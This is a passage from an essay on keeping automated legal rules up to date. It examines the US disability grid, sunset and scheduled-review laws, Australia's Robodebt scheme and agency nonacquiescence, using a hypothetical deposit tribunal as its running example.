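By the time Campbell lost in the Supreme Court, the agency had already approved a new application and found her disabled from 1 January 1981. She continued her lawsuit to get benefits for the period before that date. The judge who heard her second claim considered severe emotional complications, which the first judge had not explored.

Emotional problems can change the result because strength is the only limitation the tables measure. They leave out mental illness, poor sight, skin conditions, clumsy hands and an inability to tolerate dust. The grid does not apply to someone who has only limitations of this kind, so an official must weigh all the evidence. For someone who also has limited strength, the grid can settle the claim only in her favour. If her strength, age, schooling and experience alone lead to "disabled", the claim succeeds. If they lead to "not disabled",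 the official must consider how many jobs the other limitations rule out, and can generally refuse the claim by naming three occupations that she could still do.

The grid also does not decide a claim if the claimant's strength falls between two levels or if any of the four facts fails to match a row. The car charger in the invented tribunal is similar, because a table of ordinary damage would have no row for it.

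These exits help only when somebody finds the limitation. Campbell had no lawyer at her first hearing, and nobody told her that the result depended on how much she could lift. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work" and another that she could lift only 10 pounds. When she said she couldn't lift things, the judge did not follow up. Justice William Brennan pointed out that the judge never asked how she did her shopping. If the judge had found that she could manage only sedentary work, she would have qualified for benefits under the tables at 52. Software could ask every claimant a full list of questions, which would improve on that hearing, but it would still need an open question at the end for anything the list left out.

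Lawyers learned to look for facts that would take a claim outside the grid. A training paper from AppalReD Legal Aid, a Kentucky organisation, uses the example of Joe, a claimant who would win if the judge found that he could do only sedentary work. According to the paper, the judge will never agree to that, so Joe's representative should instead prove limitations beyond walking, standing, sitting and lifting that rule out jobs the tables assume he can do. Landlords and tenants might use similar tactics on a novelty flag, although in disability cases the extra facts may well be true and the first hearing may have missed them.

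Courts then had to decide how much an extra limitation matters. In *Bapp v. Bowen* (1986), the Second Circuit held that the agency needs a vocational expert, or similar evidence, only if the limitation significantly reduces the work open to the claimant. The Third Circuit was stricter in *Sykes v. Apfel* (2000), ruling that the agency could not simply assume that most light jobs remained open to a claimant who was blind in one eye. The agency has sometimes refused to follow appeal-court rulings in other people's claims, but these decisions have given lawyers and judges a growing body of law on when the grid applies.

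The experts whom the tables had replaced were thus used again in exceptional cases, and complaints about them resumed. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified that there were 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that a former construction worker could do. She relied partly on her own private surveys and declined to hand them over. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that her refusal did not automatically make her evidence too weak to support a denial of benefits.

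The rules for exceptions are still changing. On 28 October 2026 the agency reorganised its instructions on people who cannot do even the full range of sedentary work, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026). The new text gives officials guidelines for deciding whether a limitation reduces the number of available jobs slightly or significantly. An older ruling on the same subject remains in force.

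### A catalogue of jobs from 1991

Both the tables and the exceptions rely on the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Labor Department first published in 1938 and last updated in 1991. It lists more than 12,000 occupations, and most of the entries date from 1977. The tables use an even older edition, from the 1960s. They assume that about 200 unskilled occupations exist for people limited to seated work, and that about 85 percent of those jobs are in machine trades and at workbenches. Adding light work brings the total to 1,600 occupations, and adding medium work brings it to 2,500.

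The age of the dictionary shows most clearly outside the tables, where officials have to name actual occupations. Some refusals relied on jobs such as nut sorter or addresser, a person who addresses envelopes by hand or typewriter. Claimants sued, and judges began to doubt that anyone still hired people for such work. In *Cunningham v. Astrue* (2010), the Sixth Circuit sent a claim back for more recent evidence because the job descriptions the agency had relied on looked obsolete.

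In June 2024 the agency announced that 114 of the occupations no longer exist in significant numbers, among them reptile farmer, embalmer apprentice and photoradio operator. Around the same time it named 13 more, including nut sorter and addresser, whose continued existence several courts had questioned. Officials now need stronger evidence and a fuller explanation to refuse a claim based on one of these 13.

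The 13 occupations are good evidence that individual lawsuits can change a rule for mass claims. Claimants complained about absurd jobs, judges in several courts repeated the complaint, and the agency eventually changed what its officials could rely on. But the two lists together cover about 1 percent of the dictionary, and they came 33 years after its last update. They don't address occupations that have appeared since 1991. The agency also did not recount the 200 sedentary occupations behind the tables, and Appendix 2 still gives that figure.

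In 1998 the Labor Department replaced the dictionary with an online database, O*NET, which had too little detail about physical demands, such as lifting, for the disability programme to use. The Social Security Administration set up an advisory panel in 2008 to design its own replacement, and in 2011 it expected to start using the new system in 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began the main survey of employers in 2015, finished a second round in 2023 and published that round's final results in February 2024. The Social Security Administration committed more than $300 million to the project between 2012 and 2024, but officials still use the 1991 dictionary. The Department of Labor (2026) gave notice in February that the survey would continue.

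The agency at first wanted the new data to support its existing policy with "minimal change". It later concluded that it needed larger changes, because its regulations define sedentary, light and medium work in the dictionary's terms. Replacing the data therefore means rewriting the rules, which reopens the question of who gets benefits. The Congressional Research Service thinks new data could help some claimants and hurt others. A man who can no longer do any job in the dictionary might be refused because he can do a newer one, and a woman who was refused because she could do a job that no longer exists might now qualify.

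The Government Accountability Office reported in February 2025 that the Social Security Administration had not made these rule changes a priority. In 2021, the Social Security Administration also paused work on the software meant to hold the new data while it developed new policies. An automated tribunal could have the same problem if its designers wrote one year's price list or product categories into the definitions of its rules. Updating those facts would then require changing the law.

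### The plan to change the age brackets

In 2025 the agency seemed ready to update the data and the rules together, and listed a proposed rule on its regulatory agenda. MS NOW's *Despite campaign promises, White House eyes new changes to Social Security* quotes a Washington Post report that officials were considering dropping age as a factor or raising the age threshold to 60. Under the second option, a person with Campbell's back and schooling might have had to wait until 60, instead of 55, to be found disabled under the tables.

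ProPublica reported that the proposal could deny benefits to at least 830,000 people, mostly older blue-collar workers. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposed the rule, expected the share of applicants who qualify for the insurance programme to fall by 20 percent, with larger falls among people over 50. The agency never published the proposal, so these are estimates of a plan that outsiders knew only from leaks.

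In a letter on 17 October 2025, members of Congress told the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, that the plan could be one of the most sweeping cuts ever made to Social Security (Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz, 2025). On 13 November campaigners led by Jason Turkish, a disability lawyer, took their case to one of the president's deputy chiefs of staff. A week later Turkish said officials had assured him the rule would not go ahead, according to Axios' *Social Security not planning major disability overhaul amid criticism* (2025). A White House official said the White House had not seen any such proposal. The agency left the rule out of the regulatory agenda it released in July 2026, according to the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

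The Social Security Administration (SSA) dropped the new job data along with the age change. The same rule was expected to replace the outdated job dictionary, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). Government Executive (2025) found no specific plan or timeline for replacing the dictionary separately.

The survival of the age brackets is weak evidence of lock-in in Crootof's sense. One reason to move them is that the full retirement age was 65 when the agency drew them and is 67 for people born in 1960 or later. But a 55-year-old who has only done manual work may find it as hard to start again as Campbell would have. People who stood to lose from the plan to move the brackets heard about it, argued against it and won. The dictionary is a better example of what worries Crootof, because it is still in use even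 though hardly anyone defends it and Congress has asked about a replacement for years.

### From the first decision to federal court

State agencies make the first decision on the federal government's behalf. Of the people who applied for disability insurance in 2022 and got a decision, 34.6 percent won at this stage, as did 31.3 percent of adults in the parallel programme for people with low incomes. A claimant who loses can ask for a second look, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then for review by the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council, and can then sue in federal court.

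Hearings change many results. Judges allowed 51 percent of claims in 2024, up from 45 percent in 2023, according to NOSSCR's *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), a bulletin for claimants' representatives. The rows of the grid were the same in both years, so the increase must have had another cause, such as a different mix of claims or different findings about what people could do. One rule did change in June 2024, when the agency cut the period for past work at step 4 from 15 years to five, so it had fewer old jobs to consider when deciding whether a claimant could return to past work.

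The next stage is a lawsuit, which is expensive for both sides, but thousands of people still file one. The Social Security Administration's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed* compares new lawsuits with remands, the cases that courts send back to the agency for another decision.

| Fiscal year | New court cases | Cases sent back | Cases sent back per 100 new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12,256 | 6,072 | 50 |
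| 2011 | 14,236 | 6,223 | 44 |
| 2012 | 16,422 | 6,626 | 40 |
| 2013 | 18,779 | 6,993 | 37 |

The last column is not a true remand rate, because a case can wait in court for years. Many of the cases sent back in 2013 began earlier, when there were fewer lawsuits, so the decline may only reflect the rise in new cases. In a 2016 report for a federal advisory body, the law professors Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus estimated that courts sent back about 45 percent of the disability cases they decided, with wide differences between districts. NOSSCR reports that the rate rose slightly in 2024.

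Courts send back nearly half of the disability cases they review, but usually to have an administrative law judge reconsider one person's evidence, not to change the rules. The judge may have ignored a doctor's report, for example, or dismissed an account of pain without saying why. Since Campbell's case, a claimant whose facts match a row of the grid can dispute only the facts about herself at her hearing, not whether the jobs behind the row still exist. Most of the lawsuits that have produced new law came from claimants who don't fit the grid because of a blind eye, a mental illness or hands that cannot grip.

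The agency has occasionally changed the tables by regulation. The row used to deny Campbell benefits was for people who could communicate in English. She spoke and wrote it with difficulty but read it fairly well. A regulation that took effect in 2020 removed English from the tables, so the agency now asks only whether a person can read or write a simple message in any language. As a result, people in their early fifties who could do light work but knew no English lost a way to qualify for benefits.

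The medical list used at step 3 also changes slowly. In its regulatory plan for 2026, the Social Security Administration says it is revising its heart disease criteria for the first time since 2006, partly because of what it has learned from deciding claims. The age brackets and job counts at step 5 still date from the 1970s.

A carpet table in the deposit tribunal could divide tenants in the same way. Suppose it is based on carpets lasting ten years, and cheaper materials later cut that to six. A tenant whose carpet had an unusual backing could take her case to a judge and perhaps get a new rule for such carpets. A tenant charged for damaging an ordinary seven-year-old carpet would owe nothing under an up-to-date table, but she would have no hearing in which to dispute the charge, because the table was written for claims like hers.

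## Does scheduled review keep rules up to date?

The tenant with the seven-year-old carpet needs somebody to reconsider the table even though no case will call it into question. Scheduled review can do this because a court or legislature takes up the rule on a set date, whether or not a case has raised it. American states and federal agencies have tried it since the 1970s on thousands of public bodies and regulations. Their experience suggests that reviews usually take place when a rule will lapse without one, but often don't when the rule will stay in force anyway. In both cases the review can become a formality.

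The idea goes back at least to 1789, when Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. In an 1816 letter that Crootof quotes, he was more cautious and said he was no advocate of "frequent and untried changes in laws and constitutions".

### What happens if nobody acts

Three devices all go by the name of scheduled review, and they differ most in what follows if everyone does nothing.

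| Device | If nobody acts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a fixed date | People who want to keep the rule |
| Duty to review | The rule continues | People who want to change the rule |
| Forced replacement | The software stops deciding claims, but the rule stays in force | Whoever runs the software |

A landlords' association that likes the carpet table can normally preserve it by keeping any bill to change it off Parliament's timetable. If the table has a sunset clause, the association needs a majority to renew it, and tenants can get rid of it by delaying renewal until the table expires.

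The American law professor Jacob Gersen defended temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Lawmakers often have to act before they know what a law will do, and an expiry date makes them vote again once they have seen the law's effects. A mistaken law also does less harm if it ends sooner. The drawback is that a legislature must find the time and votes more than once. Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, has objected that each renewal also gives lobbyists another opening and politicians another chance to raise money from them.

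Lawmakers cannot learn from an expiry date what would have happened under a different rule. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás compares sunset clauses with experimental laws, which apply to one area or group for a limited time so that lawmakers can evaluate the results before extending the laws. Parliament could, for example, suspend the lawn rule in Yorkshire for two years and see whether gardens there ended up in worse condition than those elsewhere.

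### Sunset laws in the American states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Most of these laws set a date on which a public body, such as the board that licenses barbers, will close unless the legislature renews it. In 1981 the campaign group Common Cause, which had promoted sunset laws, surveyed all 35 states that then had one. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, reports that these states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, closing almost one in five, changing one in three and keeping fewer than half with little or no change.

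Closures then seem to have slowed. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* cites counts of 271 closures in the first six years and 325 by January 1989, which would leave 54 for the following seven years. The two counts come from different researchers, so the gap is approximate. Closures may have slowed because the early reviews removed the boards that hardly anyone would defend. For more recent years, *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states. Legislatures ended 21 percent of the boards or laws reviewed, or about 11 percent without Ohio, which reviews many small temporary committees.

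Many states gave up on the reviews. Daniels reports that 12 of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws later repealed or suspended them. Most of the 12 had weak legislatures, with part-time members and few professional staff. By 2001, 16 of the 32 states that reported trying sunset reviews had dropped them, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). South Carolina did so in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in. The median review in the Common Cause survey took 500 hours of staff time.

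The hearings were also small and often one-sided. In 70 percent of the surveyed states, the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the states heard only from members of the licensed professions. According to the officials who ran the reviews, legislators voted against their own evaluators' advice mainly because of pressure from professional associations. A review of the carpet table would probably attract letting agents, who know the table well, but few former tenants, who have already lost their £100.

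### Why Texas kept going

Texas has run its sunset review programme since 1977 and gives it a permanent staff. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, which closed 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 percent) and merged or transferred another 54 (9 percent). The commission claims to have returned $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985, though Baugus and Bose cite a study that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

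Closures are a poor measure of whether rules stay up to date, because most outdated rules need amending. Texas's alcohol laws are better evidence. Ordinary politics had left them almost unchanged since 1935, just after Prohibition. Then a scheduled review in 2018 and 2019 led the legislature to cut 75 types of licence and permit to 36 and to stop regulating beer and ale separately according to their strength. The commission says 80 percent of its recommendations have become law since 2001. This is probably because an agency can't continue without a bill, and the commission's recommendations can go into that bill.

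The threat of expiry can also serve other purposes. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up the bill that would have renewed the Texas Medical Board to force a special session on unrelated subjects, including which toilets transgender people could use. An agency's work may also continue after the agency expires. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission lapse by not passing its renewal bill, but another agency took over the lottery.

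### Section 610 and the attempts to give it teeth

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review, within ten years, any regulation with a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", such as small businesses. Rules don't expire if agencies fail to review them. In each review, the agency must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has drawn, and how far technology or the economy has changed since the last review. The same questions would be useful in reviewing a carpet table.

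According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules*, only 13 of the 55 agencies that answered an official inquiry in 1992 had published the review plan that the Act required. In November 1998, eight of 61 agencies listed any such reviews. Congress had not defined a significant impact, so each agency could decide which of its rules needed review. Some set a high threshold, and others argued that the impact came from the underlying statute, not the rule. Some asked whether amending a rule restarted the ten-year period for review. If it did, an agency could put off review indefinitely by making a small amendment every decade.

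*The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has reviewed or begun to review 46 rules since 1997 and has listed 388 completed actions that affected small entities since 1998. Many of those 388 may not have been due for review, so the difference may overstate how many reviews the agency missed. The Act has no penalty for skipping a review, and the think tank found no lawsuit over one. Agencies also exempt most rules at the outset by certifying that they will have no significant impact on small entities. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that agencies had done this for 73 percent of a sample of rules from 2022 and 2023.

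In January 2021, at the end of Donald Trump's first term, the US health department tried to turn this duty into a sunset clause. Under its new rule, most of its regulations would have expired after ten years unless the department had assessed them, with five years to clear the backlog. The department said a computer analysis had found that 85 percent of its regulations written before 1990 had never been edited. Santa Clara County in California and several health groups sued. The Biden administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in May 2022, before it had taken effect. By then the department thought that it had underestimated the work and that useful regulations might expire only because officials had run out of time.

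Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order directing ten agencies and offices to put expiry dates on many of their energy regulations by the end of September. Existing rules would end after a year, and new ones after no more than five, unless the agency took public comments and found reason to extend them. The order exempts permit systems authorised by statute, which considerably narrows its scope. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission responded that October by picking out provisions it considered outdated instead of putting an expiry date on its whole rulebook. For an agency that acted at the deadline, the first rules would expire only in the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to tell how many useful rules would lapse by oversight.

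Kentucky avoids accidental expiry by making renewal easy. According to notes in the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, a regulation there expires seven years after its last substantive review, but the agency can keep it by filing a letter saying it has checked the regulation against current law. Nobody has to examine the letter unless a legislator asks.

### An English pilot that lasted almost ten years

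In England, judges kept temporary court rules in force for years by repeatedly extending them. In 2015 the courts in London's Rolls Building began to let parties file documents online. The judges issued procedural rules for the system as a pilot practice direction, PD 51O. A pilot practice direction expires after a set period unless it is extended.

Briggs recounts that the drafters had worked "in a hurry", in the words of Lord Justice Birss, and that the text contained mistakes. The judges extended the pilot as more courts adopted the system, but they did not change its substance until 2025, when they retired it and dealt with the drafting errors. The pilot had been in force for almost ten years.

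A practice direction should have been easy to correct, because judges can amend one without laying new regulations before Parliament. The lawyers who used it daily must have noticed its defects. If those errors could survive repeated extensions, errors in a carpet table that only software reads probably will too. Each extension should therefore require somebody to publish what they checked and what they found, as well as a new date.

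Briggs blames the speed of technological change and the lack of a body to think ahead, not the drafters. In 2016 he recommended that a committee write rules for online courts. Parliament legislated for one in 2022, but by May 2026 the committee had produced drafts and issued no rules.

### Expiry dates for software

Crootof wants courts that use AI to have enforced updates and "some form of planned obsolescence", with a dedicated budget for both. The budget may matter most, since American states dropped their sunset reviews partly over cost and the health department withdrew its rule partly over workload. A ministry that automates deposit claims to save money will be tempted to treat spending on later reviews as waste.

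Volokh would replace AI judges every three years, rerunning his blind test on whatever programs were then available. He bases the interval on how often people upgrade their computers, not on how quickly law goes out of date. He also worries that a supreme court whose philosophy changed every three years would be a poor check on public panics over, say, terrorism. He would therefore have the evaluators serve longer than the judges, in staggered 18-year terms, though he adds that any length would do.

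Replacing the software leaves the rule unchanged. The tribunal would give its new program the same carpet table, and the program that applied the table most faithfully would win a test of legal accuracy. Volokh's evaluators choose the opinions that persuade them, so they might prefer a judge who criticised the table. But they could do so only if the test included a carpet dispute and they knew that carpets no longer last ten years.

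When the tribunal changes programs, it could run the old and new ones on the last year's 100,000 claims and compare the answers. If they disagreed on 2 percent, a person could read those 2,000 claims in about 670 hours, less than half a working year. Some disagreements would be plain mistakes, but others might show that a point nobody had questioned has two reasonable answers. The comparison would not flag the carpet claims, because both programs would still decide them the same way.

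Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, requires federal departments to publish an assessment of a system's likely impact before using it, update the assessment on a schedule, and keep monitoring the results. The government also reviews the directive itself, originally every six months and now every two years. However, departments monitor for unintended results and breaches of the law. A deduction for an unmown lawn is intended and lawful, so a department could monitor it for years and find nothing wrong. The directive also has the same weakness as section 610, because it requires review but does not switch a system off when a department misses an update.

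### What a reviewer would need to see

Almost half the states in the Common Cause survey said they lacked good measures of what an agency achieved. A deposit tribunal could do much better, because software can record every decision and the rule behind it. The difficulty is choosing records that would reveal an outdated rule.

The override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that human reviewers change, would not reveal reviewers' objections to the lawn rule. It would stay near zero because they would keep applying the rule. The tribunal would need to let reviewers uphold a decision while recording that they disliked the rule, as the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton sometimes does in a footnote, and count those notes for each rule. It would need to do the same for judges who decide a random share of the claims themselves.

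A reviewer should also see how objections to each type of deduction have changed over the years and which landlords rely most on each rule. If a few large agents use one rule for nearly all their deductions, that rule deserves a closer look.

None of these records would show that carpets now last six years. The reviewer would need facts from outside the tribunal, which the American disability programme also lacked. Whoever writes a rule could record the fact it rests on, with a source and a date, such as "carpets of this grade last ten years, trade survey, 2026". If a new survey gave a figure below eight, a review would start immediately instead of waiting for its scheduled date. Some evidence supports reviews that start for a reason. The Congressional Research Service reports GAO's 2007 finding that reviews agencies began on their own changed rules more effectively than compulsory ones,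 probably because agencies began with rules they already knew to be troublesome. The lawn rule rests on taste and has no such figure, so it would still need a fixed review date.

If the tribunal applied 200 written rules and reviewed each every five years, it would review 40 a year. If each review took the 500 hours that American states spent reviewing each agency, the work would occupy about twelve people full time. But a rule is far smaller than an agency, and if each review took 50 hours, the work would occupy little more than one person.

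The tribunal must also decide what happens to a rule that nobody renews. If the carpet table vanished, the software would have no set meaning of "damage" for an old carpet. It would be safer to end only the software's authority to apply the rule, so that human judges decided those claims until someone renewed or rewrote it. For gardens, that would give judges a manageable 2,000 claims a year, and they now lack such cases. But cleaning accounts for about 65 percent of real deposit disputes, so a forgotten renewal there could send people 65,000 claims a year, enough work for about forty judges at an hour per claim. Fearing this, officials might renew every rule in bulk, as Kentucky's letters allow. Staggering the renewal dates would make this less tempting.

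### Calabresi's alternative

Guido Calabresi, then a Yale professor and later a federal appeal judge, thought fixed review dates were a crude way to find outdated law. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), he argued that American legislatures had passed so many statutes, and found it so hard to revisit them, that the country was left with laws no current majority would pass. Sunset clauses endanger good laws as well as bad ones, because a determined minority can block the renewal of either. He proposed letting courts treat old statutes much as they treat old precedents. A judge would ask whether a statute still fitted newer statutes, precedents and the principles behind them. If it didn't, and the legislature seemed unlikely to pass it again, the court could revise it or set it aside. The legislature could always re-enact it. Sometimes a judge's threat to act would be enough to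 make the legislature update the law.

Critics replied that a legislature may leave a law alone because it is content with it, and that judges looking for the principles of the surrounding law may read their own opinions into it. Legislators might also stop repairing statutes if they expected courts to do it. Samuel Estreicher titled his review of the book *Judicial Nullification*. Calabresi tried a version of his idea in 1996, in a case about New York's ban on doctors helping terminally ill patients to die. He voted to strike down the ban, partly because it dated from the nineteenth century and lawmakers had shown little recent support for its purpose, but he would have let them pass it again if they gave clear reasons. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban the next year.

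The proposal would usefully let a court act on the lawn rule even though the rule is perfectly clear. It might also make an appeal more likely. If courts could set aside outdated rules, a tenant's chance of overturning a £90 lawn deduction might rise from, say, 2 to 30 percent, which would raise the value of her appeal from £1.80 to £27. That is still well below the court fee, so a tenants' association would probably have to pay it. Judges would also have less evidence that a rule had lost support than Calabresi assumed. Officials often show that an old law has lost support by no longer enforcing it, but software would go on enforcing the lawn rule at the same rate every year.

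British judges already have a milder power that meets some of the critics' objections. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a senior court can declare a statute incompatible with protected rights, but the statute stays in force until ministers or Parliament change it. A deposit court could have a similar power to declare a rule out of date, and the declaration could make the rule expire after, say, 18 months unless Parliament voted to keep it. Parliament would have to vote only on rules that a judge had found reason to doubt, and the lawn rule would lapse if nobody was willing to defend it.

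## When humans change the law, do the automated decisions follow?

If Parliament let the lawn rule lapse, the deposit tribunal would keep charging tenants for long grass until somebody changed its software. The body that runs such a system may fail to change it, either because it doesn't want to follow the new law or because it intends to but never gets the work done. Australia's welfare system has had one failure of each kind since 2015, and the US Social Security Administration openly refused to follow some court rulings for much of the 1980s.

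### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began piloting the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which divided the yearly pay on a person's tax record by 26. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging gave her A$500 for every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. The system sent her a request to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't show what she had earned years earlier, it issued a demand for repayment, usually with a 10 percent "recovery fee".

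Before Robodebt, officials had reviewed the largest discrepancies by hand and could ask employers for records. Justice Emilios Kyrou (2024) recounts in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that government lawyers advised in December 2014 that income averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The government went ahead without changing the law.

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard them in private and did not publish its first-level decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, 431 of these decisions questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 accepted it. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. This was the first of his five such rulings, according to a minister's remarks in the Department of Social Services'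 *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and had invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply left two of his questions unanswered.

The department had paused the scheme in January after public complaints. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for ministers. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

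Crootof expects rules in code to last partly because code is hard to see and to amend, but Robodebt's code was easy enough to stop that the department had already done so once. After Carney's ruling, the department could have ended the scheme or appealed to the tribunal's second level, which usually publishes its decisions. Instead it accepted each ruling only for the person who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. Its lawyers found no legal error to appeal in the rulings, yet the department felt free to reject their reasoning because some tribunal members accepted averaging. In May 2018 an internal recommendation opposed one appeal because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

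Galanter's repeat players avoid bad precedents by settling before a judge rules. The department avoided one by not appealing, even though it lost hundreds of times. The winners had no reason to appeal because their debts had been set aside, and the department, which did have a reason, feared how an appeal would be decided. The department also didn't tell tribunal members hearing later cases about Carney's ruling, although Australian government bodies have a duty to litigate fairly.

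Nobody told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse rulings either. The manager of the department's appeals branch admitted to the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person, although the staff had other work. A language model could now sort 13,000 decisions by legal conclusion overnight, and it would be hard to overlook 431 that cast doubt on the same method. But some of the department's lawyers had read the rulings, so getting them read would not have been enough.

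Lawsuits in the Federal Court led to the scheme's end. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government dropped her debt, which left little for a court to decide. Lawyers then brought a case for Deanna Amato. In September the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later the court declared Amato's debt unlawful with the government's agreement. The scheme formally ended in June 2020.

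The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them. The New Daily reports that several people took their own lives while the department was pursuing them for false debts. The government later cancelled the averaged debts and repaid the money.

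### After the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies set up systems to spot tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions and bring those rulings to senior officials. It also called on the government to publish the business rules behind automated decisions and to consider giving some body the power to audit them. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

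The new tribunal that replaced the old one in 2024 must publish any decision that its president thinks involves a significant conclusion of law. The president can send an important question to a panel that includes one of the tribunal's most senior members, and other members must usually take the panel's answer into account. The tribunal can also order an agency to attend, and must report systemic problems to ministers.

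Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he gave his account, believes that with these powers it would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle. The new powers make a ruling much harder to bury, but none that he describes sets a deadline for an agency to change its software.

### When Social Security declined to follow the courts

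The US Social Security Administration did publicly what the Australian department did quietly. In 1981 and 1982 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, ruled that the agency could not stop someone's disability benefits without evidence that their condition had improved. The agency obeyed in the cases it had lost, but then published notices telling its officials, including its administrative law judges, to ignore the rulings in everyone else's claims, a practice lawyers call nonacquiescence.

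The difference between the Ninth Circuit's rule and the agency's mattered because the agency was reviewing its rolls in the early 1980s. It stopped the benefits of nearly half a million people, and more than 200,000 of them got their benefits back on appeal. A Californian who could afford to wait and sue would win under the court's rule, while a neighbour with the same bad back who couldn't would lose under the agency's.

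The agency said that a national programme needed one set of rules, and that it was responsible for running the programme. Courts issued orders against the practice. One Ninth Circuit judge, Harry Pregerson, compared it to nullification, the claim by some American states before the Civil War that they could disregard federal laws. In 1984 two federal prosecutors announced that they would no longer defend cases in which an agency had defied its local appeal court. That year Congress voted unanimously to require evidence of medical improvement. The House of Representatives also wanted to make the agency either follow an appeal court's ruling or take it to the Supreme Court, but the final act left that out.

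The agency retreated in stages, and under a 1990 regulation it adopted a standard procedure. When an appeal court's decision conflicts with its policy, the agency publishes an acquiescence ruling, which explains the decision and how officials should apply it to claims in that court's region. Since 1998 the agency has generally had 120 days to do this, and in the meantime it must start identifying pending claims that the decision could affect. People the agency turns down before it publishes the ruling can ask it to decide again if they show that the ruling might change the result.

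When a ruling conflicts with agency policy, the procedure requires the agency to publish a document for its human officials by a deadline, and it gives a second chance to people whose cases were decided in the meantime. Its weakness is that the agency itself decides whether there is a conflict. If its lawyers read the ruling narrowly enough, the agency never has to publish anything.

### The argument for refusing

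The main scholarly defence of nonacquiescence is *Nonacquiescence by Federal Administrative Agencies* (Estreicher and Revesz, 1989). Estreicher had earlier defended percolation, and the two arguments complement each other. An American appeal court's ruling does not bind the other appeal courts, and in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the federal government may reargue an issue it has lost against a different party. If an agency accepted its first defeat nationwide, the first court to rule against it would in effect decide the issue for the whole country.

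Most people accept that an agency may keep its policy in regions where no court has rejected it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Nonacquiescence*, ignoring a court within that court's own region has drawn the most criticism because it challenges the court's authority most directly. Estreicher and Revesz defend this practice only as a temporary measure that lets an agency run its programme uniformly while it makes reasonable attempts to persuade the courts. In *The Uneasy Case Against Intracircuit Nonacquiescence* (1990), they reply to critics that Congress made agencies the primary policymakers for the statutes they run, so an agency is not in the same position as a trial court, which must simply obey.

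Diller and Morawetz (1990), in *Intracircuit Nonacquiescence and the Breakdown of the Rule of Law*, answer that Congress did not choose nonacquiescence when it decided to govern through agencies. They also argue that the practice encourages agencies to violate the separation of powers and treat people unequally. This second argument seems especially strong for benefit claims, because few poor claimants will sue to make an agency apply a rule their local court has already laid down.

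Robodebt would fail even on Estreicher and Revesz's terms. Some tribunal members disagreed with Carney, which gave the department a respectable reason to seek a ruling from a higher body, but it worked to avoid one. The Social Security Administration's defence is also weak, because it did not take the Ninth Circuit's medical-improvement rulings to the Supreme Court.

The deposit tribunal would have less excuse than either for not following a court ruling. It would answer to a single court, so following that court's rulings would never mean applying different rules in Leeds and Bristol. If the ministry thought a ruling on chargers was mistaken, it could follow the ruling while the software also recorded what the decision would have been under the old rule. After a year, the ministry could show the court how the two rules compared on real claims, without having imposed the old one on any tenant.

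### A changed law and an unchanged system

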